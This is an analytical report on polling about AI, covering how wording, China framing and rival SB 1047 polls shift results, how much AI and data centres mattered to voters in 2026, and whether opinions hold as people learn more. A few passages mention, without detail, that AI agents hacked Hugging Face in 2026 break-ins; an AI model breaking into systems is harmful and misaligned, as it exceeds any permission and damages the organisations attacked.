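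Across all seven countries, a proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if its purpose was safety. Having governments write the rules, or applying them internationally, added only about 3 points each. Respondents in both Britain and America strongly preferred proposals aimed at safety and also preferred governments to firms, but only the British clearly preferred international rules. These preferences did not vary with political ideology.

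The 12 points may look small next to a split of 80% to 20%, but the two figures measure different things. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not decide between them. A gap of 12 points means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time overall. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed, then

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56

which makes *p* about 61%. That is a clear preference for safety, but far from four to one. One reason is that respondents also had two other features to consider. Another is inattention. About 44% of Americans and 38% of Britons failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed. The seven-country figure also includes China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest.

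The order of the options also affected answers in the experiment. People chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, a gap nearly as large as the effect of safety. Because Lundgren and Tallberg assigned the features at random, the order effect did not distort their results. But a pollster who always lists the cautious option first could add several points to support for caution from people who aren't reading closely.

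### Mentioning China

Naming an adversary in a poll question can change opinions on a policy. Schuman and Presser found that support for sending troops to another war like Vietnam was about 15 points higher when they added that the aim would be to stop a communist takeover. FlowingData's *Survey answers and framing the question* describes a New York Times comparison of tariff polls. Fewer than half of respondents were favourable when asked about tariffs in general, but support was higher when the pollster mentioned China.

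The largest apparent effect of question wording in polling on AI comes from *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), a May 2024 online survey of 2,000 registered voters by the conservative group America's New Majority Project. At first, 66% of voters wanted limits on AI development and 19% wanted Americans to develop it as quickly as possible. The pollster then told them that slowing down could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader, and asked whether that or rapid development in the United States was the greater risk. Chinese leadership was chosen by 43% and rapid development by 36%. The pollster next asked whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an agreement on limits, and then repeated the original question. Support for limits had fallen to 50%, and support for speed had risen to 33%.

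Hearing about China was probably the main cause of this change, but the survey isn't proof, because it had no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China. People who are asked the same question again may also suspect that the pollster expects a different answer. Respondents had also heard only one side of the argument, and nothing about the dangers of a race. Even so, limits led by 17 points.

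A randomised experiment published in January 2019 gives a reason to doubt that mentioning China always makes Americans want faster AI development. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) told about 2,000 Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead, others read one of two articles warning of a catastrophic war, and a control group read nothing more. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the article about staying ahead did little to change support for investment in military AI, while one of the warnings reduced it by 27%. The experiment is old and concerned only military AI, and everyone, including the control group, had already been told about the arms race.

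Polls that set safety against competition also show little sign that naming China weakens support for caution. About 80% chose the careful option when Fox News named China, compared with 77% when Harris named no rival and 76% of those who took a side when Ipsos mentioned "the rest of the world". Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Naming China may matter less in these polls because their questions also mention safety or risk, whereas America's New Majority Project asked two questions solely about China.

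Polls that make people choose between racing China and holding back can also miss a more popular option. Time reported on an AI Policy Institute poll about China that included a "third path" of continued development with guardrails, which the institute says people overwhelmingly wanted.

### "Regulate" and other vague words

Replacing a verb with one that means almost the same thing can change people's answers. In an American experiment from 1940, which Schuman and Presser later repeated, far more people said the government should not "allow" speeches against democracy than said it should "forbid" them. "Regulate" is even more open to interpretation because it covers anything from a label on a chatbot to a licence that the government can withdraw.

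In AIPI's 2024 survey of Californians, support for AI safety rules fell when the question mentioned enforcement. 74% wanted the state to require safety measures for advanced models, and 5% didn't. Only 53% supported a new "Frontier Model Division" to check that companies complied, though the requirements would mean little without such checks. The share who were unsure rose from 20% to 34%, a larger increase than in opposition, which rose to 13%.

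Liability was more popular than the new division. AIPI found that 70% supported holding developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms and 9% opposed it. AIPI asked directly about liability, which national pollsters hardly covered, but the result comes from one state, and few people would excuse a company for a catastrophe.

Leaving out a time limit can raise the apparent fear of extinction from AI. In April 2023, YouGov set no time limit, and 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. In a Rethink Priorities poll that month, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The same respondents answered for both periods, so the difference between those two figures can't be due to the sample.

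The answer options also affect how optimistic people seem. Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 46% expected equal amounts of each. Rethink Priorities let people choose between several degrees of good and harm, and 48% leaned towards good. Monmouth also described computers that think for themselves, which may have made people more pessimistic.

In its 2019 research, GovAI asked some people whether "AI" should be carefully managed, and asked others about "robots" or both together. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that the term made no difference to their answers.

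### Rival polls on California's SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 published polls that seemed to show opposite majorities. The bill would have required developers to plan how to prevent their most powerful models from causing mass casualties or damage. It covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, according to The American Prospect. California's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of the industry's best practices if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

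AIPI, which supported SB 1047, asked 1,000 Californians about the bill in July. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, promoted an August poll of 1,005 likely voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full questionnaire for the August poll. In September, AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation, and put them to 1,018 likely voters (AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

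| Poll, 2024 | Description of the bill | Case for | Case against | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if developers took no precautions | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Fearmongering and red tape that push companies out and hurt small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency to determine how companies can develop AI, with fines of tens of millions for small startups that don't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats" | None | Companies would leave and take investment and jobs with them | 28% | 46% |
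| AIPI and Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and civil lawsuits | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Power would become concentrated in the AI industry, and open-source AI would suffer | 62% | 25% |

Rosenblatt's respondents read nothing about safety, the purpose of the bill. In the previous question, they had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs. The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. But the bill would have affected a startup only if it could spend $100 million on one model, and few people would call such a startup small. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

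AIPI's July question was fairer because it gave both sides' arguments. It still favoured the bill, since it described liability as applying only to developers who had both caused a catastrophe and failed to take precautions, which few voters would oppose. Supporters' results also varied. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which co-sponsored the bill, found 77% support in May, while AIPI found 65% in early August and 70% later that month.

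Two polls in the same month put support at 65% and 28%. They weren't a controlled experiment, but most of the 37-point gap must come from the questions, because it is far too large to be sampling error and public opinion can't have swung that far in a few days.

The September poll is the best guide to what Californians thought, because a critic of AI regulation helped to write it. It found 62% support, which is between AIPI's earlier results, so AIPI's wording had probably not inflated support by much. However, its question didn't mention jobs or companies leaving the state, which may be the most persuasive arguments against the bill. Ball's concern about open-source AI probably meant little to most voters.

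The September poll also tested the effect of naming endorsers. When AIPI gave voters the arguments in more detail, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents. When it named prominent people and organisations on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The supporters' lead shrank mainly among Democrats, from 37 points to 18, while among Republicans it went from 11 to 9. One likely reason is that the named opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and the supporters included Elon Musk. AIPI asked everyone both questions, so the comparison isn't a randomised test, but the result is what one would expect if Democrats took cues from their party's leaders.

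### Federal pre-emption of state laws

The same problems affect polls on pre-emption, where a federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. Republican leaders in Congress twice tried to add pre-emption of state AI laws to other bills in 2025. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, asked 1,022 voters about a version that would have lasted ten years (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*). Toscano and Stone asked about state regulation in their 2026 survey for the Institute for Family Studies. The institute had already warned against pre-emption, and in 2025 it had found voters against it by about three to one. The two Californian polls on SB 1047 included related questions.

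| Poll | What respondents had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | A provision in the budget bill to stop states regulating AI for ten years | 59% oppose |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Congress should not stop states from regulating AI and technology, because this could weaken protections for children | 70% agree |
| Toscano and Stone, 2026 | States should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home | 62% agree |
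| AIPI and Ball, 2024 | California should lead if Congress does nothing, or only the federal government should act, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws | 47% to 34% for California |
| Rosenblatt, 2024 | Whether policies for safe and responsible AI are best made at the federal or the state level | 51% federal, 25% state |

Opposition to pre-emption was 11 points higher when Common Sense Media's question mentioned children. The same people answered both questions, so a difference in samples doesn't explain the gap. The lower figure is the better measure of opinion on pre-emption itself, though voters may also have disliked the ban's ten-year length or the budget bill that contained it.

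Rosenblatt's result is compatible with the others, though it seems to contradict them. Someone can think that Washington would make the best rules and still want California to act while Washington does nothing. They wouldn't necessarily want to stop the states from regulating when there are no federal rules to replace theirs. Such views would also explain why most Americans told Annenberg that the federal government should lead, while 73% of Common Sense Media's respondents wanted both levels to regulate.

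Only one question in the table, which Ball helped to write, gives an argument for pre-emption, and it reduced the lead for state action to 13 points. By contrast, the Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that voters in one Californian congressional district opposed their Republican representative's efforts to "weaken" AI laws. That verb is loaded, since supporters of pre-emption would describe it as replacing fifty sets of rules with one.

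### Which findings survive

More Americans support a pause than oppose it in every version of the question tried so far. The lead was 56 points in YouGov's first poll and 26 in Rethink Priorities' more neutral one. It was still 17 points in September 2026, when Public First reminded people of the benefits of continuing. Supporters of limits on AI development also outnumbered supporters of speed after two questions about China. When Lundgren and Tallberg described safety and innovation in neutral terms, more people favored safety.

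Public support for caution can look like four to one or three to two, depending on whether people can say they're unsure and what the pollster sets against safety. It isn't certain that more than half of Americans want a pause. Support for a particular law is even less stable, since one hostile description turned a large majority for SB 1047 into a plurality against it.

No one seems to have described a pause the way the Chamber of Commerce described SB 1047, as an order from bureaucrats that would cost people their jobs. Support for a pause might withstand that description better than support for an unfamiliar state bill, because a pause is a simpler idea and many people have heard of it. But opponents would surely use such language if Congress voted on a pause.

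## How much AI matters to voters

Very few Americans mention AI when pollsters ask them to name the country's most important problem. But in an election-day poll that CNN reported in November 2026, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor. These results can both be right because pollsters measure how much an issue matters to voters in different ways.

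With an open question, people answer in their own words, and with a list question, they pick one issue from those the pollster offers. In both formats, the issues compete, since someone who picks the cost of living can't also pick AI, and someone asked for the biggest problem will usually think of the cost of living first. With a rating question, the pollster asks how important each issue is, one at a time. AI doesn't compete with other issues in this format, because a voter can call every issue very important.

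### What people name unprompted

The best-known open-ended question is Gallup's monthly "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2025). Gallup sorts the answers into categories, and the closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup (2026) recorded 1% for this category in December 2025 and April 2026, and less than 0.5% in the other months from November to May. The June and July results were no different (Gallup, 2026).

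Gallup found that in April, 28% of respondents named the government or poor leadership as the most important problem, and 11% named immigration. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that between 24% and 44% named an economic problem in every month from January 2023 to September 2026.

Gallup accepts more than one answer. The categories add up to between 133% and 143%, so people give about 1.3 or 1.4 answers each. The 1% for AI therefore includes anyone who named it second, which makes it look even smaller. But some worry about AI probably ends up in other categories. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier. These workers might well answer "jobs" or "the economy" when asked about the country's biggest problem.

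The question is also about the most important problem today, so someone who expects AI to become dangerous in ten years has no reason to name it. Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, too early for the technology figures to show any effect of the break-ins that made news later in the summer or of the September calls for a slowdown.

Other pollsters let people name several issues. In December 2025, AP-NORC asked adults for up to five that they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. About four in ten named health care and about a third named the cost of living, according to the Associated Press' *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025). Even with five choices, people most often named issues that affect their household budgets.

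### One choice from a list

A poll that asks voters to pick their most important issue from a list can't measure how much they care about issues left off it. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) covers a poll from early in the year in which 48% of likely voters said the economy would matter most to their vote, 17% said immigration and 11% said health care. Another five issues, including climate change at 2% and energy policy at 1%, bring the total to 95%. AI therefore can't have had more than about 5%, and Rasmussen probably didn't offer it as an option.

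A Reuters/Ipsos poll before the November midterms had a similar result, with 48% choosing the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That leaves 13% for AI, all other issues and people who weren't sure.

About four in ten midterm voters in the AP Voter Poll called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The Greek news site Newsbeast, in *Δημοσκόπηση AP*, adds that crime, health care and immigration ranked lower. Neither report mentions AI among the top issues. Too few voters may have chosen AI to report, but more likely it wasn't an option, and voters who cared most about it would have had to choose something else.

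These polls clearly show that most voters put an issue other than AI first. They can't show whether 1% or 5% of voters put AI first, a difference that could matter in a close election.

### Rating each issue

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) has the clearest rating of AI, because Pew asked about it separately from data centres. In the survey, published in October, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which ranked it 11th of 16 issues. The table shows some of the other issues.

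| Very important to their vote, 2026 | All registered voters | Supporters of Republican candidates | Supporters of Democratic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Health care | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| Immigration | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Abortion | 46% | 43% | 49% |
| Gun policy | 45% | 54% | 40% |
| **AI** | **44%** | **34%** | **54%** |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% | 15% | 66% |

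Almost nobody names AI as an issue unprompted, but 44% of voters called it very important when asked. That is slightly below the average of 51% for the 16 issues in the poll. The shares for all 16 add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. A voter could therefore give AI that rating without it influencing their vote.

Democrats rated AI about as important as immigration. The 20-point gap between the parties is close to the 22-point gap AP-NORC found in September on whether AI is developing too fast. Democratic politicians therefore have more reason than Republicans to campaign on AI, though Democratic voters still rated eight other issues as more important.

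High ratings are common on this kind of question. Before the 2018 midterms, Gallup (2018) found that a majority of registered voters rated 11 of 12 issues extremely or very important. The exception was the investigation into Russian involvement in the 2016 election, at 45%. The share of voters who choose the top rating distinguishes issues better. In September 2024, 90% of registered voters told Gallup (2024) that the candidates' positions on the economy would be extremely or very important to their vote, but only 52% chose "extremely".

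For the same reason, the 23% who called AI and data centres crucial in the poll CNN reported are a better measure than the 56% who chose either of the top two ratings. About nine in ten gave one of those ratings to the cost of living, and about as many did to corruption. Some of the 23% must have considered several issues crucial, so the share who voted mainly because of AI and data centres was probably much smaller.

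### AI or data centres?

Even the 23% is hard to interpret, because the question combined AI with data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Someone could call AI and data centres crucial because he fears superintelligence, or because he expects a new data centre to raise his electricity bill, even if he enjoys using ChatGPT.

The networks also describe the question differently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. CBS is probably reporting the same question as CNN, since CNN's two figures add up to 56%. If voters were asked about "AI data centers", many would have thought only about the buildings.

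Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Gallup worded the question like its long-running one about nuclear power plants, which 53% opposed in the same survey. In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth were concerned about local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself.

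The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 adults published in June, similarly found 65% opposed to a local data centre. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". The researchers also asked people who didn't support a data centre what one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Much of the opposition seems to be about local harms that a company could compensate people for. But someone worried about superintelligence might also take the money, reasoning that stopping one building wouldn't stop AI.

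Concern about AI is linked to opposition to data centres. CBS News found that most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data centre in their community. Voters who thought AI will help society were more open to one. This doesn't show that dislike of AI causes the opposition, because a fight over a data centre could also make people dislike AI, and Democrats are more negative about both AI and data centres.

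As in the questions about voting, people cite AI more often when prompted. When the University of Virginia gave people a list of five possible influences on their opinion, including AI development, nearly 80% said all five had influenced them. But when Gallup asked opponents to answer in their own words, few mentioned AI. AI is probably a real but secondary reason for many people, who agree that it matters once they are reminded of it.

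In a YouGov poll from late May and early June, 60% of Americans opposed data centres in their community, but only 48% said that building new ones was bad for the country. At least 12% of adults therefore objected to a local data centre without thinking the country would be worse off. People who wanted to slow AI down by limiting computing power would have reason to oppose data centres everywhere.

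Pew's results are the most useful here because it asked about AI and data centres separately, although on different scales. Pew found that 44% of voters called AI very important. On data centres, 61% said they dislike political leaders who support building them nearby, including 43% who dislike this "a lot", and 8% said they like it. The importance of AI on its own to voters is therefore probably closer to Pew's 44% than to the 56% in the election-day poll. Frontier models presumably matter even less to voters, since Pew asked only about "AI".

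### Britain

YouGov's tracker of the most important issues facing Britain lets people choose up to three answers from a list. At least until 2025, the list included subjects such as the economy, health, immigration, crime and housing, but not AI, so even people who thought AI was the most serious problem couldn't choose it. The tracker is good evidence that Britons care a great deal about the economy and immigration, but it doesn't measure how much they care about AI.

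The nearest thing to an open question on AI in Britain is one Rethink Priorities asked in 2024 about likely causes of human extinction, to which 9% of adults would answer AI. People have far fewer likely causes of extinction to choose from than national problems, which include hospital waiting lists and rents, so the share who would have named AI as the country's most important problem was probably close to the American 1%. Opinion may have changed since, but British pollsters would need to ask an open question to find out.

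### Are quiet majorities weak?

Politicians can often ignore a majority that doesn't care much. They lose votes over an issue only if some people care enough to switch sides and the rival candidate offers something different. If 1% of all voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap between the candidates would change by 2 points, which decides only close races. AI companies care about AI policy constantly and can pay for lobbyists and campaigns.

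In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those staff, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living and 6% chose AI and data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. Staff who don't expect AI to be a top issue for voters have little reason to advise a senator to spend time on a frontier AI bill, even one that most voters support.

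CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates in the election. Many of them may have backed Republicans who also opposed data centres, so the result doesn't cleanly test whether the issue can outweigh party loyalty. But it does show that a party can take an unpopular position, or none, and keep its voters.

The main reply is that an issue can become more important to voters very quickly after an event. In June 2022, shortly after the elementary school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy. Gallup (2022) reported that the figure was 17 points lower four months later, and gun policy was back in the middle of the list. But Congress had passed a gun law in June, while attention was high. A policy that most voters already support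 may need only a few weeks of attention to become law if politicians have a bill ready, although the Uvalde case can't prove that attention caused the law to pass.

An issue also matters more to people when a policy starts to cost them money. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of adults who named health care in AP-NORC's open question grew from about a third to about four in ten. Between those polls, the government cut spending on Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, and decided to end subsidies for private insurance. AI could also come to matter more if many people lose their jobs to it. A cyberattack on a little-known company is less likely to have that effect.

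The break-ins and the calls for a slowdown in 2026 gave voters an obvious reason to care more about AI, but in October it still ranked only 11th on Pew's list of issues. AI may have become more important to voters, but Pew's report has no earlier rating to compare. It did not draw level with the economy, as gun policy did after the Uvalde shooting.

Opposition to data centres turned into political action. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* shows angry residents at local meetings from Minnesota to New Jersey, where critics complained about noise, property values, energy and water. Dozens of local governments had imposed moratoriums by the time HotHardware covered Gallup's poll. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns.

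It is harder to say whether data centres won them any votes. Ohioans who opposed a local data centre voted for Brown, according to CBS News (2026), but so did those who rated the economy badly, and many in both groups would have voted for a Democrat anyway. Pew's figures are better evidence. They show that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support local data centres and 8% like them, so a candidate risks very little by opposing one. That holds even among Republicans, of whom 44% dislike such leaders, 14% like them and 42% don't mind either way.

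Data centres are easier to oppose than frontier models because residents can see the building, or at least the plans for it, and a local council can often refuse permission. Towns have no such power over whether OpenAI trains its next model, so a majority that wants frontier models tested has to persuade Congress or the president, where the issue competes with other national issues.

A quiet majority may still have some influence. Despite dismissing warnings about AI, Trump signed the September accord with technology companies five weeks before the election. Public worry may have influenced him, though the heads of AI companies were also asking for action. But the accord is voluntary. Voters who seldom think about AI may be satisfied when a politician does something, and are unlikely to check whether anyone can enforce it. Democrats now control Congress, and 54% of their voters call AI very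 important, so they have more reason to write a binding law. But those voters care much more about the economy and health care, and will probably judge the new Congress on those first.

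## Whether opinions hold when people learn more

Someone who rarely thinks about AI may still have a firm opinion about it, or may make up an answer when a pollster asks. An advertising campaign by the AI industry, or a year without incidents, probably wouldn't change firm opinions but might change made-up ones. Pollsters seldom test which kind of opinion they are recording, so most of the evidence is indirect.

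### What people know

In Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2024), 40% of British adults said they hadn't known that the leading AI companies aim to create a superintelligence. The true share was probably higher, since people don't like to admit ignorance. Only 21% thought trying to create one was a good idea, though the other 79% presumably include people who were unsure.

Only 31% of respondents were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. Respondents tended to think the models were best at maths and worst at sounding sympathetic, which Public First called almost the opposite of the truth at the time. A fifth thought an AI as smart as a human already existed.

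This ignorance matters more for some questions than for others. People can sensibly want safety tests for medicines without knowing chemistry, and the same goes for AI models. But someone who first hears of superintelligence in a survey can't have weighed up a ban on it. They might become more alarmed on learning that several companies are trying to build it, or decide that it can't be so dangerous if large companies are working on it openly.

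Many people also see merit in both sides of the argument. Public First asked respondents to choose between keeping the UK at the technological frontier (39%) and developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead (43%). When it showed them arguments for each side, they agreed with all of them almost equally. In the United States, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% expected both. A reminder of the other side might be enough to change such people's answers to a question about slowing AI, even if they learned nothing new.

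Some support is conditional. Public First let respondents say that a policy wasn't necessary yet but might be later. Only 17% wanted a ban on new AI research straight away and 40% called a ban a bad idea, but around half were open to one at some point. If support for such a ban jumped after a disaster, many of the new supporters would be people who already thought it might become necessary.

Americans have heard more about the subject since then. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as following them, so some may have read only a headline.

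### Stable totals

In October 2026, 62% of American registered voters told Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that roughly the same share said so in August 2025. Between the two polls, AI agents hacked Hugging Face and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The October poll included 3,526 registered voters and had a margin of error of 2 points. The margin on the change is therefore about 3 points, so the comparison would detect a large rise in fear but could miss a small one.

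Reuters' comparison works only because both figures cover registered voters. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* puts the August 2025 figure for all adults at 58%, with 20% disagreeing. Comparing that 58% with the 62% for registered voters would show a rise of 4 points, mostly or entirely because the second figure leaves out people who aren't registered to vote. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), which is a similar result from a somewhat different question.

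In the same two Ipsos polls, the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike rose from 49% to 57%. The polls could therefore detect a change in opinion, which makes the steady 62% better evidence that opinion on that question held.

Opinion can change and then change back between two polls with similar results. RMG Research has asked American voters three times whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for the country, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. In July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad, and by March 2026 the two were tied at 39%. Someone who saw only the 2023 and 2026 polls would think opinion had barely moved and miss the 20-point lead for "good" in 2025. If all three polls had about 1,000 respondents, as the last one did, the margin of error on the drop in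 that lead from 20 points to zero is about 8 points, so the drop was almost certainly real.

Even a total that never moves doesn't show that individuals are stable. Let *b* be the share of all voters who switch from yes to some other answer between two polls, and *c* the share who switch to yes. Then

change in the total = *c* − *b*

The total stays the same whenever *b* and *c* are equal. If 62% say yes in each poll, *b* and *c* can each be anything from 0 to 38%. At 38%, everyone who hadn't said yes in the first poll would say yes in the second, an equal number would stop saying yes, and only 24% of voters would have said yes both times. Nobody expects that much switching, but two polls of different people can't rule it out. People who answer at random also help keep totals steady. If 40% of voters answered by tossing a coin, they would add about 20 points to "yes" in every poll.

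Interviewing the same people again reveals *b* and *c* separately, and shows who switched. A third interview helps separate persuasion from guessing, since someone who answers yes, then no, then yes again has probably not been persuaded twice. One drawback is that people who know they will be asked about AI again may start paying more attention to it than other voters do.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed many of the same people twice in 2026, and the share of them who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points. That net change could mean that 5% switched to this view and 1.6% switched away from it, or that 20% and 16.6% did. The first would mean that most people have a settled view on regulation, and the second that more than a third changed their answer within a few months. Ipsos could run a similar test, because it drew its August 2025 sample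 from a standing probability panel (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025).

### Voters and AI researchers

AI experts were less cautious about AI than the public in October 2023, as would be expected if knowledge made people less cautious. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 American registered voters and 120 AI experts, all of whom had recently published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. Both groups rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from advanced AI, from job losses to human extinction, then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

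Significantly more voters than experts wanted to slow or pause AI progress, while more experts wanted to maintain or accelerate it. Voters also rated the risks as more likely and more damaging. But the two groups ranked the risks similarly. Both considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical ones. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would have left this to the technology companies.

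The survey is a poor guide to what voters would think if they knew as much as the experts, because the two groups differed in many ways besides knowledge. The experts came from all over the world, their average age was 32, and about 84% were men. In the AIMS survey that same year, women were more supportive than men of slowing AI, so the shortage of women among the experts could explain part of the gap. The experts' careers also depend on AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their data can't show whether experts are complacent or voters are alarmist.

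Both samples were also weak. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts emailed agreed to take part, despite an offer of $50 for ten minutes. The voters came from an opt-in panel, and weighting raised the design effect to 2.8. The 396 voters whose answers counted therefore provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 141, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Both groups had also just rated 18 dangers, which may have made them more cautious about the pace of AI.

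The public and specialists may not be very far apart on the risk of extinction. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but the average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. In Public First's survey, 24% of British adults saw a greater than 10% chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within 100 years, and the rest gave a lower figure or had no view. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results give little reason to think that people fear extinction simply because they know little about AI.

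### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A before-and-after survey measures the effect of learning more directly, because it compares the same people's answers at two points. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ran one at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

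About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, because respondents chose from seven ranges. Most respondents (61%) gave the same answer both times.

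| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had heard less beforehand changed their answers more, which suggests that newcomers' estimates of the risk are not settled. The last row is based on only two people who changed their answer. The measure of familiarity is also flawed, because Kestin and Soares asked about it only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might well have decided that they hadn't known much before.

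The audience was very unlike the public. Before the talk began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Few sceptics attend a talk by someone who has written a book with that title. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. If none of the forty had changed their estimate, the average rise would have been about 4 points.

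The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. Kestin was also the event's moderator and Soares its speaker, so both had an interest in finding that it made a difference. The event probably did raise fear of AI among attendees, but a talk by an optimist might have lowered it just as easily. Nobody asked attendees whether companies should slow down.

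### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll is meant to show what a cross-section of the public would think after hearing more than one side. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The organisers survey a sample of the public, then give participants balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, then answer the same survey again.

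In the best versions, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating. The effect of deliberation is then

(change among participants) − (change in the control group)

If support for a law rises by 10 points among participants and by 4 in the control group, deliberation accounts for 6 of the 10 points. The other 4 probably come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

In October 2025, Stanford brought together 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. They discussed proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, including its rules for AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build and use AI systems. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports control groups of 273 and 67 people. The law covers programs that make decisions about people, such as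 whom to hire, and has little to do with frontier models, so the exercise can't show whether an informed public would want a pause. The Colorado group was also so small that only a large shift in its opinions would stand out from chance.

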